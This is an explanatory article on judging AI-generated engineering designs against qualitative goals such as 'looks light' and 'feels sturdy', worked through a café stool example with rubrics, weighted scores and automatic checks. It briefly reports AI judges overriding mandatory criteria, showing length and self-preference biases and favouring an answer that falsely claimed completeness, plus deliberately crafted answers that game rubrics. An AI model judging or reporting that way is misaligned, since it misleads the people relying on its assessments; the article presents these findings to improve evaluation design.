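# Evaluating AI-generated engineering designs against qualitative human design objectives

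## Generated designs and qualitative design objectives

A generated design is a sketch, a structure or a computer model of a part that an AI system or an optimisation program has produced, usually at a designer's request. Evaluating it means deciding whether it does what the designer wanted. Software can calculate some of this, such as how much a bracket weighs and how far it bends under a load. But designers also want a chair to look light, a handle to feel secure or a kitchen tool to be worth owning. No instrument measures these qualities, so people judge them, though engineering researchers have begun to use AI models instead.

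### Kinds of generated design

Teams use concept sketches and product images at the start of a project, when they are still deciding what to make. An image model generates a picture from a text description, sometimes with reference pictures. The system in *Creative Product Design under Brand Image Constraints* (2026), for instance, makes product images for brand owners and leaves the final decision to human designers. A reviewer sees a flat image, perhaps with a caption, and has to imagine the back of the object, its weight and its mechanism. Much of the research on judging concepts uses hand-drawn sketches. *From Concept to Manufacturing* (Picard, Edwards and colleagues, 2023), for example, used ten sketches of milk frothers, each with a handwritten description underneath. AI images look finished whether or not the idea works, so results from hand-drawn sketches may not apply to them.

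Topology optimisation starts from numbers. It is a computation that decides where material should go so that a structure is as stiff as possible for a given amount of it. The engineer marks out the space that the part may occupy, specifies the supports, the loads and the material, and sets the fraction of the space that material may fill. The program divides the space into small cells and works out which of them should be solid. In the usual formulation it minimises the compliance

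C = Fᵀu, subject to V ≤ f·V₀,

where F lists the loads, u the displacements they cause, V the volume of material, V₀ the volume of the available space and f the permitted fraction. A low C means that the loads barely move the structure. The output is a solid shape, often one that no engineer would have drawn. In *TO-Agents* (2026), Stewart, Chen and Ahmed show it to reviewers as six views (top, bottom, front, back, left and right), with nearer cells in darker colours so that depth is legible. The optimisation itself need not involve AI at all. In their system language models write the settings, look at the result and change the settings for another run.

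A computer-aided design (CAD) model is a precise, editable computer description of a part or assembly. Cars, buildings, medical devices and consumer goods are all designed using CAD models, and *Large Language Models for Computer-Aided Design* (Zhang, Le and colleagues, 2025) calls CAD the industry standard for 3D modelling. Many CAD models are parametric, which means that the file stores the steps that produce the shape as well as the shape itself. *PR-CAD* (2026) describes these steps as a sequence of operations, such as sketching an outline and extruding it into a solid. If an engineer changes a hole's diameter, the software rebuilds the part.

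Text-to-CAD systems turn a written request into instructions for building a shape. The output of *CRAFT* (2026) is a program in OpenSCAD, a language for describing solid shapes, which an engineer can run, edit and reuse. Commercial software has moved in the same direction. Autodesk, a large CAD vendor, advertises editable geometry from text prompts and spatial constraints on its product page *Neuronale Technologie*, and Wong's *Is Text-to-Code a Precursor to Text-to-CAD?* (2026) covers prompts that generate modelling code for the CAD system Onshape. The reviewer can rotate the model on a screen, measure it and read the program, but some information may still be missing. AI Central's blog post *Fabrication Engineering* (2026) complains that text-to-CAD tools return shapes with no construction history, no tolerances (how far each dimension may stray) and no material. *CRAFT* and Autodesk's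 page are counterexamples to the claim about construction history. The missing material is a bigger problem for a reviewer, who may assume one without noticing.

These systems now rarely fail to produce a shape. In *Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation*, de Curtò, Guillén and de Zarzà (2026) gave language models 97 mechanical design problems. The four best models produced a valid mesh (a surface made of small triangles) 98.97% of the time. Validity is a minimal requirement, since a valid mesh can still represent a bracket that is clumsy or wrong for the job.

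### What makes an objective qualitative

A qualitative objective is a design goal that the designer states in words and people judge without an agreed direct measurement. Two designers can disagree about whether a bracket looks light, for example, without either being mistaken. With mass, if two engineers multiply the same volume by the same density and get different answers, one of them has made a mistake that a third can find. Stiffness, the load divided by the deflection it causes, can be checked in the same way once everyone agrees on the load.

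Appearance is the most familiar kind of qualitative objective. Stewart and colleagues explain that an optimiser cannot simply take it as an input, because appearance results from many design decisions together and no single parameter controls it. For example, a designer who wants a phone stand to branch like a tree, as in their study, has no single parameter to adjust to make it more tree-like.

Feel in use covers whether a product seems sturdy, sits well in the hand or has controls that make sense, all of which are hard to judge without the object. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), a test for image generators, nevertheless assesses whether a pictured product shows reasonable industrial design logic, and gives ergonomic grip, interface placement and structural integrity as examples. A picture provides some evidence about the shape of a grip but none about its weight or texture. Structural integrity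 is an odd example because engineers can calculate it from geometry, material and load, though an image does not reliably provide any of these.

Usefulness and originality come up most often in research on early concepts. In *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity* (2019), a study of software concepts, two expert judges scored each design from 1 to 5 on originality and practicality, which is similar to usefulness. Originality meant being new and not found in similar applications, and practicality meant being straightforward and appropriate for actual use in a specific context. These definitions are sensible, but Picard and colleagues treat novelty as distance from the other designs in the set, whether or not the design suits the task. They do so because people find it easier to explain why two designs are alike than why one is more novel. This distance is a measurable proxy for the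 quality that matters.

Qualitative judgements are still not arbitrary. Experts on a panel often agree well enough for their average judgement to be informative, though the level of agreement varies with the quality being judged.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a design meets its written requirements, from validation, which checks that it serves the people and the purpose it was made for. In NASA's systems engineering handbook, verification answers the question "Was the end product realized right?" and validation answers "Was the right end product realized?" Verification needs the requirements document and some measurements. For validation, the handbook recommends realistic conditions and, where possible, the actual users.

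A design can meet its written requirement and still fail the people who use it. *The "Average Man"?* (Daniels, 1952), a US Air Force technical note, gives the example of a doorway built to the height of the average man, about 5 feet 9 inches. If the requirement specified that height, the doorway would pass verification, but about half of the men using it would have to stoop. By Daniels's figures, 95% of Air Force men could have walked upright through a doorway 6 feet 1 inch high. More careful measurement would not have found the fault, because it was in the requirement. Daniels also searched the records of 4,063 men for those near the average, roughly the middle 30%, on ten body measurements useful for clothing. None qualified on all ten, so a requirement to fit "the average user" would have described none of these men.

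One remedy is to check the requirements before anyone builds to them. Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011), in a presentation to a systems engineering symposium, apply verification and validation to the requirements themselves. Verifying a requirement means checking that it is complete and correct as a requirement, and validating it means checking that it represents what the customer needs. For example, a required height of 5 feet 9 inches is clear and measurable but may still be the wrong height for the customer. Written criteria for a qualitative goal can go wrong in the same way.

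The word "validation" also has a narrower meaning in work on AI judges, which are AI models that score or rank designs in place of a person. Validating a judge means checking that its scores can stand in for experts' scores. A team can validate a judge and still not know whether users will like the product, because the experts may be wrong about the users.

### From design intent to chosen design

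Between what a designer wants and what a team finally picks lie several translations:

design intent → design brief → criteria → judge's score → chosen design

Design intent is what the designer wants the design to do and be, including what goes unsaid. For example, a designer may want a desk lamp that looks light and feels sturdy. The brief is the written statement of what the design is for, who will use it and what it must be like. A criterion is one explicit condition or scale for checking the design.

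A designer may leave sturdiness out of a brief because it seems too obvious to mention, but a generator has only the written brief to work from. Stewart and colleagues observe that preferences are often incomplete, implicit or contested. In *BrickBench* (2026), a test in which AI agents build toy-brick models, the agents' models satisfied their prompts well but lacked the proportion, part usage and surface detail of human work. Five raters who knew LEGO design, shown an AI model beside a human one, correctly identified the human one in 323 of 360 ratings. The pairs were matched only on number of parts, and the raters were not asked which model was better, so the result measures a visible difference rather than a preference. *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity* found that the way a team presents requirements also influences how creative the designs are.

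Turning the brief into criteria narrows its meaning. "Light" might become "uses little material", "has a slender stem" or "has a pale finish", and each would favour a different lamp. Measuring originality as distance from other designs also narrows its meaning, because a lamp would score highly if it were shaped like a boot or produced no light.

Scoring also raises the question of what the number measures. *DesignTaste* (2026), which uses a model to score AI-generated visual designs, draws on the psychologist Samuel Messick's account of validity, which requires evidence for each interpretation of a score. *DesignTaste* states its criteria openly and reports five dimensions separately. Readers can therefore see which qualities the judge was told to assess, but not whether it assessed them. Earlier work on model judges of dialogue found biases towards answers in a certain position, longer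 answers and the model's own output. Judges are also limited by their inputs. Most of the judges that Edwards, Tehranchi and colleagues (2026) built for *AI Judges in Design* receive the design task, the name of the quality, a rating scale and nine example descriptions with an expert's ratings, followed by the new sketch and its text. These judges are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. Such a model can estimate from a drawing whether the lamp would feel sturdy, but it can't test that estimate on a physical lamp.

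The last step is choosing a design, and how the candidates are presented affects the choice. In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) asked 156 drone hobbyists and engineering students to pick the best of 2, 8 or 16 AI-generated drones from renderings, performance figures or both. People who saw only the figures were best at finding the top performer. Those who also saw renderings were less accurate and leaned towards conventional, symmetrical drones. "Best" in that experiment meant simulated flight performance, so the result doesn't mean reviewers should never see pictures. For the lamp, figures alone would leave out half of what the designer cares about. A single total score also hides differences that matter, because a very elegant but wobbly lamp and a plain but solid one can get the same total.

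### Why automate the judging, and what errors cost

Generators have made designs easy to produce, but evaluating them still takes a lot of work. Edwards and colleagues describe expert evaluation as slow, expensive and sometimes inconsistent, and in the studies that rely on it most, panels have to rate hundreds or thousands of ideas. Comparing designs with one another takes even more work, because the number of comparisons grows with at least the square of the number of designs. Picard and colleagues needed 360 questions to cover ten milk frothers, each asking which of two sketches was more like a third. Stewart and colleagues call human evaluation the central bottleneck in topology optimisation, where a designer may want to look at the result after every run, and they also cite fatigue as a problem.

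People also contradict themselves. Picard and colleagues reproduce figures from an earlier study in which eleven raters answered some of the milk-frother questions twice. The most consistent rater gave the same answer 91.6% of the time and the two least consistent 41.6%, below the 50% expected from coin-tossing. All eleven percentages are multiples of one twelfth, so each rater probably repeated only twelve questions, and the low figures may be partly due to chance. GPT-4V, a 2023 model, repeated its own answers 94% of the time on 50 questions. This consistency is useful, but it does not show that the model's answers were correct.

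An AI judge could rate a sketch in seconds, and Edwards and colleagues argue that a handful of expert ratings can serve as examples for scoring thousands of designs. But if the judge applies a wrong definition of "light", the error affects the whole pool rather than a single sketch. Wrong rejections are harder to notice than wrong acceptances, since nobody builds the discarded design and finds out that it was good. They matter even at the sketch stage because early design decisions determine 70–80% of a product's life-cycle cost, according to expert estimates that Picard and colleagues cite.

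A wrong verdict often leads to a product that people dislike or a late redesign. According to NASA's handbook, failing validation after passing verification can add time and cost, and in some cases end a project. With other products, users get hurt, even when the objective sounds like a matter of taste, such as whether a screen is clear. *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems*, a list from the FDA, the US medical device regulator, includes pumps whose screens do not make clear which unit to enter, so a user may type a patient's weight in pounds instead of kilograms. For a drug dosed by body weight, that more than doubles the dose.

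On 18 March 2025, a Cozy Mk IV light aircraft lost engine power on its approach to Gloucestershire Airport and came down short of the runway. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that a plastic air induction elbow had softened and collapsed (AAIB, 2025). The owner, who had installed the 3D-printed part, understood from the vendor that its material had a glass transition temperature of 105°C, the point at which a rigid plastic begins to soften (AAIB, 2026). AVBrief's *3D-Printed Part Failure Causes Cozy Mk IV Crash* reports that two samples from the failed part had glass transition temperatures of 52.8°C and 54.0°C. Nothing in these facts suggests that AI designed the elbow. But a human or AI reviewer working from pictures could not have detected the problem, because a plastic that softens at 54°C can look just like one that stays rigid up to 105°C.

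## Turning a design goal into criteria

Before a person or model scores designs, the team has to decide what a word such as "light" means. The result is usually a rubric, a set of criteria with instructions for scoring each one. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics to educational measurement and describes their criteria as written out in words, organised, independent of one another and checkable by different evaluators.

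Suppose a café owner asks for counter stools, 65 cm high, that "feel sturdy and look light". A designer could start sketching from that request, but no one could yet use it to score the sketches.

### Whose goal it is and what the brief leaves out

The two halves of the request concern different people. Sturdiness matters to the person sitting on the stool, who can feel it, while people entering the café see whether the stool looks light. The owner, who lifts the stools onto the counter at closing time, may also mean that they should weigh little. The team should agree on who makes the final decision about each phrase. Otherwise, two judges may disagree because they have different goals in mind, and the team will mistake this for careless scoring.

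The designer can learn what the owner means by "sturdy" by showing them a dozen existing stools and asking which ones they would buy or send back, and why. This helps more than asking for a definition, because the owner will probably just give a synonym. The designer also needs to know who will sit on the stools, whether people will rock on them and what furniture will stand nearby.

The team also has to identify requirements that seemed too obvious to mention. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a walking tour for elderly people, which needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the request mentions neither. Similarly, the café owner will not say that the stool must stay upright when a customer leans over to pick up a bag. AI systems often miss such requirements. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) graded reports from three AI research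 tools against 2,593 criteria written by people. Missed unstated requirements and poor synthesis of information together made up 45–50% of the failures. A rubric that lists only what the brief mentions would fail to catch many missed requirements of this kind.

The team should draft the criteria before it sees the candidate designs. Zhang and colleagues had their annotators work from the request alone so that no annotator could fit the criteria to an answer they already liked. Existing stools that are not among the candidates can still help the team revise the criteria.

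### Four established methods

Quality function deployment, which Yoji Akao and Shigeru Mizuno developed in Japan from the late 1960s, translates customers' wishes into characteristics that engineers can set. Its main tool is a matrix known as the house of quality. The team lists the wishes down the side, each with an importance, and measurable characteristics along the top. In each cell it writes how strongly the characteristic affects the wish, usually as 9, 3, 1 or nothing. The priority of characteristic j is

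Pⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢⱼ,

where wᵢ is the importance of wish i and rᵢⱼ is the number in the cell. Say that sturdiness has an importance of 5 and a light look 4. If leg thickness affects the look strongly (9) and sturdiness moderately (3), its priority is 4 × 9 + 5 × 3 = 51. Sideways stiffness, which affects only sturdiness (9), gets 45.

A triangular grid above the matrix, called the "roof", records which characteristics conflict, and it is the most useful part for the stool. The bending stiffness of a solid round leg grows with the fourth power of its diameter, so a leg half as thick is only a sixteenth as stiff. The method shows the team both the customer's wishes and this conflict before anyone draws anything. But the numbers in the matrix cells are the team's opinions, and adding them up treats a light look as a sum of separate contributions, when it may depend on the proportion of seat to legs.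 *How Should We Measure Creativity in Design Studies?* (Miller, Hunter and colleagues, 2020) adds that the method is hard to use on early concepts.

Kansei engineering replaces the team's opinions with measured reactions. Mitsuo Nagamachi developed it in Japan from the 1970s, and *kansei* is a Japanese word for feelings and impressions. Researchers first collect words that people use about a type of product. They then assemble a varied set of examples, record the features of each and ask people to rate every example on scales between opposite words, such as 1 for "looks light" and 7 for "looks heavy". Finally they fit a statistical model that links features to ratings. In its simplest form it might be

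heaviness rating = b₀ + b₁ × leg thickness + b₂ × seat thickness + b₃ × (1 if the finish is dark, 0 if not).

If b₁ were 0.08 per millimetre, making the legs 10 mm thicker would move the average rating 0.8 points towards "heavy". The designer learns which change is likely to help, and the evidence comes from people like the café's customers. However, the model leaves out any feature that nobody recorded. It may also attribute an effect to the wrong feature. If all the thin-legged stools in the set are steel, the data can't separate thinness from material. Photographs would be enough for rating "looks light", but people would need to sit on the stools to rate "feels sturdy".

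For originality, many engineering researchers count features instead of asking for impressions. Shah, Vargas-Hernandez and Smith (2003), in *Metrics for measuring ideation effectiveness*, proposed four measures of idea generation: novelty, variety, quality and quantity. The novelty of an idea is

M₁ = Σⱼ fⱼ Σₖ S₁ⱼₖ pₖ, where S₁ⱼₖ = 10 × (Tⱼₖ − Cⱼₖ) / Tⱼₖ.

The index j runs over the design's attributes and k over the design stages, such as concept and detailed form. The factors fⱼ and pₖ weight each attribute and stage by importance. Tⱼₖ is the number of ideas in the set, and Cⱼₖ is the number that share this idea's solution, so a rare solution scores close to 10 and a common one close to 0.

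Shah and colleagues tried the formula on 46 air-powered devices from a student contest. The attributes were thrust (weight 0.35), medium of travel (0.35), motion (0.20) and number of parts (0.10). Only two devices travelled on water, so water scored 10 × (46 − 2)/46, or about 9.6. An ordinary jet-driven car on wheels got 3.28 overall, and a device that flung a projectile with a burst of air got 8.46.

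Anyone can repeat this calculation and see where a score came from, but it leaves out how a person reacts to the idea. The students' ratings of each other's devices had a correlation of 0.62 with the formula's scores, which is fair agreement (1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together, and 0 that they were unrelated). A score also depends on the other ideas in the set. If a generator produces ten more stools with the same leg layout, the first one's novelty score drops. The method also has trouble with sets in which some ideas have more attributes than others, according to *Refined metric for a-posteriori novelty assessments* (2021). A literature review, *Uses of the novelty metrics proposed by Shah et al*, found that few of the papers citing the metrics apply them as published and that many of the rest modify them. Two studies that both report "Shah novelty" may therefore have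 measured different things.

The variety measure applies to a whole set of ideas. Shah and colleagues sort the ideas into a tree and give 10 points for each branch that differs in physical principle, 6 for working principle, 3 for form and 1 for detail. One student's set of golf-ball collectors, all variations on a shovel with wheels, scored 2.6, and another student's more varied set scored 8.7. The café's designer could use this measure to check whether twenty generated stools are distinct ideas or variations on a few.

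Teresa Amabile, a psychologist, took the opposite approach in her consensual assessment technique. She asked experts in the field to rate products for creativity, working alone and without a definition. They compared the products with one another rather than with a fixed standard. The technique assumes that experts can recognise creativity even if they can't define it, and if the judges agree well enough, their ratings are averaged into a score. Five furniture makers could rate the sturdiness of prototype stools in the same way. Their ratings would reflect details missing from any checklist, such as a creak or a slight give in a joint. But a designer whose stool scored 3 out of 7 wouldn't learn what to change. Expert panels are expensive, but Edwards and colleagues report that researchers often call the technique the gold standard.

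The choice of judges matters too. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which experts' and novices' ratings of poems correlated at only 0.22, and another in which their ratings of short stories correlated at 0.89.

Amabile's method and Shah's can give different answers about the same ideas. Miller and colleagues compared them on 932 student sketches of milk frothers. The experts' quality ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the Shah scores. For novelty the correlation was about −0.1, so the ideas that experts found novel scored slightly lower, if anything, on Shah's formula. The researchers had told their experts to treat novelty as being original and surprising, so this was not a pure test of Amabile's method.

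To find out why, the researchers asked four people to arrange ten of the sketches by similarity while thinking aloud. They talked mostly about how each device frothed the milk and what it looked like, and little about its power source. The weights that Miller and colleagues attribute to the Shah approach are instead highest for power source (10), followed by frothing method (6) and form (3). Talking time is a rough measure of importance, and arranging sketches by similarity differs from judging novelty. Still, a team has to decide what it means by "novel" before it picks a method. Counting suits a team that wants to know whether its generator repeats itself, while expert judgment is better for finding ideas that would surprise a product designer.

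### Criteria for the stool

The team can borrow from the four methods, though none produces a finished rubric for the stool. The house of quality shows that thin legs and stiffness conflict, and a Kansei study could show which features make a stool look light. Next, the team needs to split the goal into criteria. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) recommends that each criterion test a single requirement, state what counts as a pass and make sense without the others. "Slim, stable legs" tests two requirements, so a judge has no correct way to mark legs that are slim but unstable.

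Chen and colleagues distinguish three types of score: a single overall rating, separate ratings for separate qualities, and yes-or-no checks. Yes-or-no checks are the easiest to apply consistently. When Sharma and colleagues let AI judges award partial credit, agreement with human graders was 0.53–0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.72–0.76 for yes or no. Some of that drop is to be expected, because a third option gives people and models one more way to disagree. Yes-or-no checks can't record degree, such as whether a stool looks slightly light or very light, and Zhang and colleagues concede that this loss of nuance may matter in highly subjective tasks.

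If the team wants a graded scale, it should define the points on it. Miller and colleagues report that raters in earlier engineering studies had trouble with a scale without defined points and scored inconsistently. In their own study, raters instead answered concrete questions, such as whether the device would froth milk. The café's designer could define 1 as looking as heavy as the present stool and 5 as looking as light as a particular stool the owner admires.

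The rubric below uses yes-or-no checks. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from a furniture standard.

| Criterion | What the team wants to know | Is it a proxy? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A load of 2,000 N on the seat leaves no permanent bend | Will it hold people? | No, this is a strength requirement | 5 |
| With a 700 N person seated, a sideways push of 150 N at seat height does not tip it | Is it safe to lean on? | No, this is a stability requirement | 5 |
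| The same push moves the seat by no more than 5 mm | Does it feel sturdy? | Yes | 3 |
| The legs are no more than 20 mm thick | Does it look light? | Yes | 3 |
| Seen from the front, material fills no more than 20% of the rectangle around the stool | Does it look light? | Yes | 3 |
| Four out of five customers, shown a front view, say it looks lighter than the present stool | Does it look light? | Partly: real opinions, but of a picture | 3 |
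| It weighs no more than 3.5 kg | Does it look light? | Yes, and a weak one | 1 |

Two rows check a requirement directly, and the others measure something that usually goes along with the quality the owner asked for. Sway is a reasonable proxy for sturdiness because people notice when a seat moves under them. Mass is a weak proxy for looking light, since a hollow black drum can weigh 3 kg and still look heavy. If the owner also wants stools that are easy to lift, mass should be a separate criterion in the rubric because it measures that directly.

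### How a weighted sum can hide a failure

Weights let a team say that strength matters more than leg thickness. Tkachenko and colleagues label each criterion critical, major or minor and give it 5, 3 or 1 points, as in the table. In *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of professional tasks for AI models from ByteDance's Seed team, experts mark each criterion as essential, important or optional and also weight it from 1 to 10. For positive weights and yes-or-no checks, the usual total is

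score = Σ w v / Σ w,

where w is the weight of a criterion and v is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

Suppose a generator removes one leg to make the stool look lighter. The feet of both versions lie on a circle with a radius of 200 mm. The stool tips when the sideways push times the seat height exceeds the seated person's weight times the distance from the centre of the stool to the line between two neighbouring feet. With four legs, that distance is 200/√2, or 141 mm, and the stool tips at 700 × 141/650, or about 152 N, so it just passes. With three legs, the distance is 100 mm, so the stool tips at about 108 N and fails.

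The weights in the table add up to 23. If the three-legged stool passes everything else, it scores 18/23, or 78%. A sound four-legged stool with legs 24 mm thick and a slightly fuller outline fails two of the proxies for a light look and scores 17/23, or 74%, so it ranks below the three-legged stool, which tips people onto the floor.

Raising the weight for tipping to 10 would reverse this particular result, but enough small virtues could still outweigh a dangerous fault. It is safer to treat such criteria as a gate:

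final score = 0 if any must-have criterion fails, and the weighted sum of the other criteria if none does.

Sharma and colleagues separate mandatory from optional criteria and warn that a score of 60% can mean either a dangerous gap or a sound answer that lacks polish. Their total still adds both kinds together, so a team that uses such a formula should look at the mandatory results separately.

The gate should also be a fixed rule that runs after the judge finishes. Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges let other strengths outweigh mandatory requirements, even when people wrote the rubric. In one case, the rubric required complete code. The judge noted that one answer failed this requirement but still chose it because it explained the problem better.

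### Trying the criteria on good and bad designs

A rubric can look sensible and still favour the wrong designs, so the team should try it on designs whose merits it already knows. Tkachenko and colleagues do this with text. For each task they collect five answers from a strong AI model and three from a weak one and calculate, for every criterion c,

e(c) = pass rate among the strong answers − pass rate among the weak answers.

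A positive value suggests that the criterion identifies better answers. A criterion is deleted if its value falls below −0.10 or if a model flags that an evasive or weak answer could satisfy it.

The café's designer could test the mass criterion on five stools that the owner likes and three that the owner rejected as flimsy. If three of the five liked stools and all three flimsy ones weigh less than 3.5 kg, the criterion gets a score of 0.60 − 1.00 = −0.40, and the designer should drop it as a sign of a light look. The test is rough with only eight stools, because a single flimsy stool shifts the score by about 0.33.

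The strength criterion will probably get a value of zero, since all eight stools have survived in use. Tkachenko and colleagues advise leaving out basic criteria that any existing model would pass, which makes sense when the aim is to rank answers. A product team should still check strength, because a generator can propose a stool that breaks.

Known designs can reveal only the faults they happen to have. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberate search for other faults. One AI model writes a bad answer that still satisfies every criterion. A second model confirms the defect, a third revises the rubric to catch it, and the cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, an answer that correctly named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia earned full marks, because the rubric checked only the name of the capital. In another, a wrong definition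 of convergence passed because the criterion required a definition without specifying what a correct one contained.

A designer can attack the stool rubric in the same way. One possible stool has four steel tubes for legs, each 16 mm thick, with thin wires crossing diagonally between them on all four sides. The seat is a slightly domed sheet of thin steel. The frame hardly sways, the feet are far enough apart, and the stool weighs about 3 kg. In the front view, the back wires line up exactly with the front ones and the legs hide the side wires, so material fills only about 16% of the rectangle. Customers who see that picture say it looks light. The stool passes all seven criteria and scores 100%.

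But the stool misses both halves of the goal. The seat pops down with a click when someone sits and pops back up when they stand, so nobody would say it feels sturdy, even though nothing has bent permanently. From the café door, which is off to one side, the eight wires no longer line up, and the stool looks like a cage.

The designer can repair the rubric by showing customers several views, including the one from the door, and by asking people who sit on a prototype whether anything moved or made a noise. Another bad stool may still pass, because each repair covers only the faults people have thought of.

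### Rubrics written by AI models

Writing a rubric by hand takes time, but an AI model can draft one in seconds. Several recent studies have tested how good such drafts are, but all of them graded text, such as answers to questions, research reports or computer code, rather than engineering designs.

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of rubrics written by AI and by people. They collected 1,147 pairs of AI answers for which people had recorded a preference, choosing hard cases in which the worse answer was often longer, neater or more confident. AI judges then picked the better answer with no rubric, a rubric the judge model had written itself, or one written by people. GPT-5.1 chose correctly 54.6% of the time with its own rubrics and 82.9% with human ones, where chance would give 50%. Across seven judge models, the gap between self-written and human rubrics was 22 to 28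 percentage points, and about 27 for most models.

More computation did not make GPT-4o-mini more accurate. It was right 48.0% of the time when it used four of its own rubrics and 46.8% when it used 32. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% accuracy with only two criteria picked at random from the human rubrics, compared with 58.0% with a complete rubric of its own.

The difference lay in the content of the criteria. Five automatic methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of what each method wrote matched no human criterion. One request was for a program to convert every possible database query from one language to another, which is not realistic. The human rubric gave credit for acknowledging this and covering a stated subset of queries. The model's rubric required particular software libraries and a complete solution, so it favoured an answer that falsely claimed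 to handle everything. A model could make the same mistake when writing criteria from a brief for a stool that has 5 mm wooden legs and never flexes.

The 27-point gap probably overstates the difference on ordinary tasks, because the researchers selected pairs that would mislead a judge. The human rubrics also had advantages beyond human authorship, since two annotators worked on each one, a senior reviewer merged their versions, and the team checked the rubrics against further answers.

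Newer models have not closed the gap. In *From Cases to Criteria*, Deng, Huang and Zhao (2026) tested 230 of the same pairs later that year. Their judge was right 47% of the time with rubrics that a model wrote from the request alone and 75% with human rubrics. Their method, which lets the model reuse individual criteria from old human rubrics, reached 53%. The gap was much smaller on health conversations, where their method reached 52% and physicians' rubrics reached 56%.

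When Sharma and colleagues had a model rewrite expert criteria with added qualifiers and examples, agreement between the AI judge and human graders fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. They think the longer wording shifted the meaning and emphasis, but they did not test this separately. Short examples in the experts' own criteria, however, raised agreement by one to three points.

Testing and revising a machine-written rubric improves it. Yang and colleagues found that, across nine sets of paired answers, rubrics revised through their cycle of attack and repair identified the better answer 77% of the time, compared with 70% for first drafts. Tkachenko and colleagues measured how closely the ranking of answers under a generated rubric matched the ranking under an expert's rubric. The correlation rose from 0.36 for first drafts to 0.43 after two rounds of additions and deletions, which is still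 low. They recommend that experts always review the generated rubric.

Researchers disagree about whether a model should draft the criteria first. For *Xpertbench*, a model drafted each rubric and experts then developed it. Tkachenko and colleagues also favour this order and expect it to save a lot of time. Sharma and colleagues had people write the rubrics from scratch, because a reviewer who starts from a model's draft may accept its priorities. None of these studies compares the two approaches directly. Given how many human criteria the models missed, a cautious team would write down its own must-haves first and then ask a model what is missing.

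It is unclear how far this applies to stools. The models were weakest at working out what a short request implies, and design briefs are often short. Many of a physical product's unstated requirements also concern touch, wear and use, which could make them harder for a model to infer.

### Examples in place of words

A designer who can't define "looks light" can usually point to stools that look light. Examples can also convey a combination, such as thin legs under a thick seat, that would be awkward to split into criteria. They take little effort to provide. In small trials with 50 designs, Edwards and colleagues got the best results by showing an AI judge nine designs that an expert had rated, and showing it 15 or 20 worked no better.

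People can learn from examples as well. Miller and colleagues gave psychology students at least 20 hours of rater training, with very good and very poor cases chosen by experts as benchmarks. The students' novelty ratings of the milk frothers correlated at 0.74 with the experts' ratings. Their quality ratings correlated at only 0.50, and the students also agreed less with one another on quality. The examples may have been enough to show them what an unusual frother looks like, but judging whether one would work well probably took engineering knowledge they lacked.

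Examples also don't show which of their features matter. If all nine light-looking stools are pale birch, a judge may conclude that "light" means pale. The designer can guard against this by including a dark stool that looks light and a pale one that looks heavy, but only if they anticipate that colour could mislead the judge. A set of wooden stools is also little help in judging one made of bent steel.

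In *RubricRAG* (2026), models wrote more human-like rubrics when they saw human rubrics for similar questions, but the gains from simply adding examples were modest. Deng and colleagues explain how a rubric from a similar case can mislead. If someone wants a hotel for two nights at no more than $300 in total, the rubric from an earlier request for a hotel at $300 a night sets the wrong limit and leaves out taxes and fees. Similarly, a rubric for bar stools would leave out most of what matters in a stool for a nursery.

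For the café, the designer can use both written criteria and examples. Written criteria suit the must-haves, because a stool that tips over should fail no matter which example it resembles. For "looks light", the designer can write one short criterion and attach a few example stools that the owner has already rated, with a note explaining each rating.

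## Testing geometry, function and strength automatically

Software can check some written criteria without a judge. A deterministic check is a calculation that always gives the same answer for the same design, such as measuring a leg or adding up the mass of the parts. These checks suit requirements about dimensions, the number and fit of parts, stability and strength. Qualitative objectives such as "feels sturdy" and "looks light" depend only partly on things software can calculate, so the team has to separate those out and leave the rest to people or an AI judge.

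### How much of "sturdy" a calculation can cover

Suppose the café owner also wants a lower stool for the tables, with a seat 45 cm from the floor. One person sits upright on it and another pushes sideways at seat height. By the same rule as for the counter stool, it starts to tip at a push of

F = W·b/h,

where W is the sitter's weight, h the seat height and b the horizontal distance from the sitter's centre of mass to the line between the two feet on the far side. A 75 kg person weighs 736 N. With b = 0.18 m and h = 0.45 m, the stool tips at 736 × 0.18/0.45, or about 294 N, which is roughly the weight of a 30 kg load. The counter stool in the rubric tipped at about 152 N, mainly because it is taller and its feet are closer to the centre.

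A program can take h and b from the CAD model and repeat this calculation for every stool a generator produces. The result depends on the sitter's position, the load and the floor, so a careful team would run several cases. If the sitter leans 10 cm towards the far side, b drops to 0.08 m and a push of 131 N is enough to tip the stool. An empty stool weighing 3.5 kg tips at about 14 N. If the coefficient of friction between the feet and the floor is below b/h, here 0.4, the stool slides instead of tipping.

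A low value of F is a good reason to reject a stool, since people who nearly fall off it won't call it sturdy. A high value is a much weaker reason to accept one, because the formula treats the stool as a single rigid block. It leaves out faults such as a loose joint, a springy seat or one short leg, which a sitter may notice long before the stool is close to tipping. The rubric's limit on sway covers some of these faults, but the team still has to test prototypes with people to learn how much movement they accept before they stop calling a stool sturdy.

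All these calculations need a valid solid. If the model's surface has a gap or passes through itself, the software cannot reliably distinguish inside from outside, and the mass and centre of mass may be wrong. Most automatic checks therefore test validity first.

### Why distance from a reference model misleads

Much of the research on text-to-CAD systems relies on a different automatic check, which compares the generated shape with one reference shape. The usual measure is Chamfer distance. The software scatters points over both surfaces, finds the nearest point on the other surface for each one, and averages the squared distances:

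CD(A, B) = mean over a in A of min |a − b|² + mean over b in B of min |b − a|²,

where A and B are the two sets of points and each minimum runs over the other set. Identical shapes score close to zero. This makes sense when a program reconstructs an object from a 3D scan, because only one shape is right.

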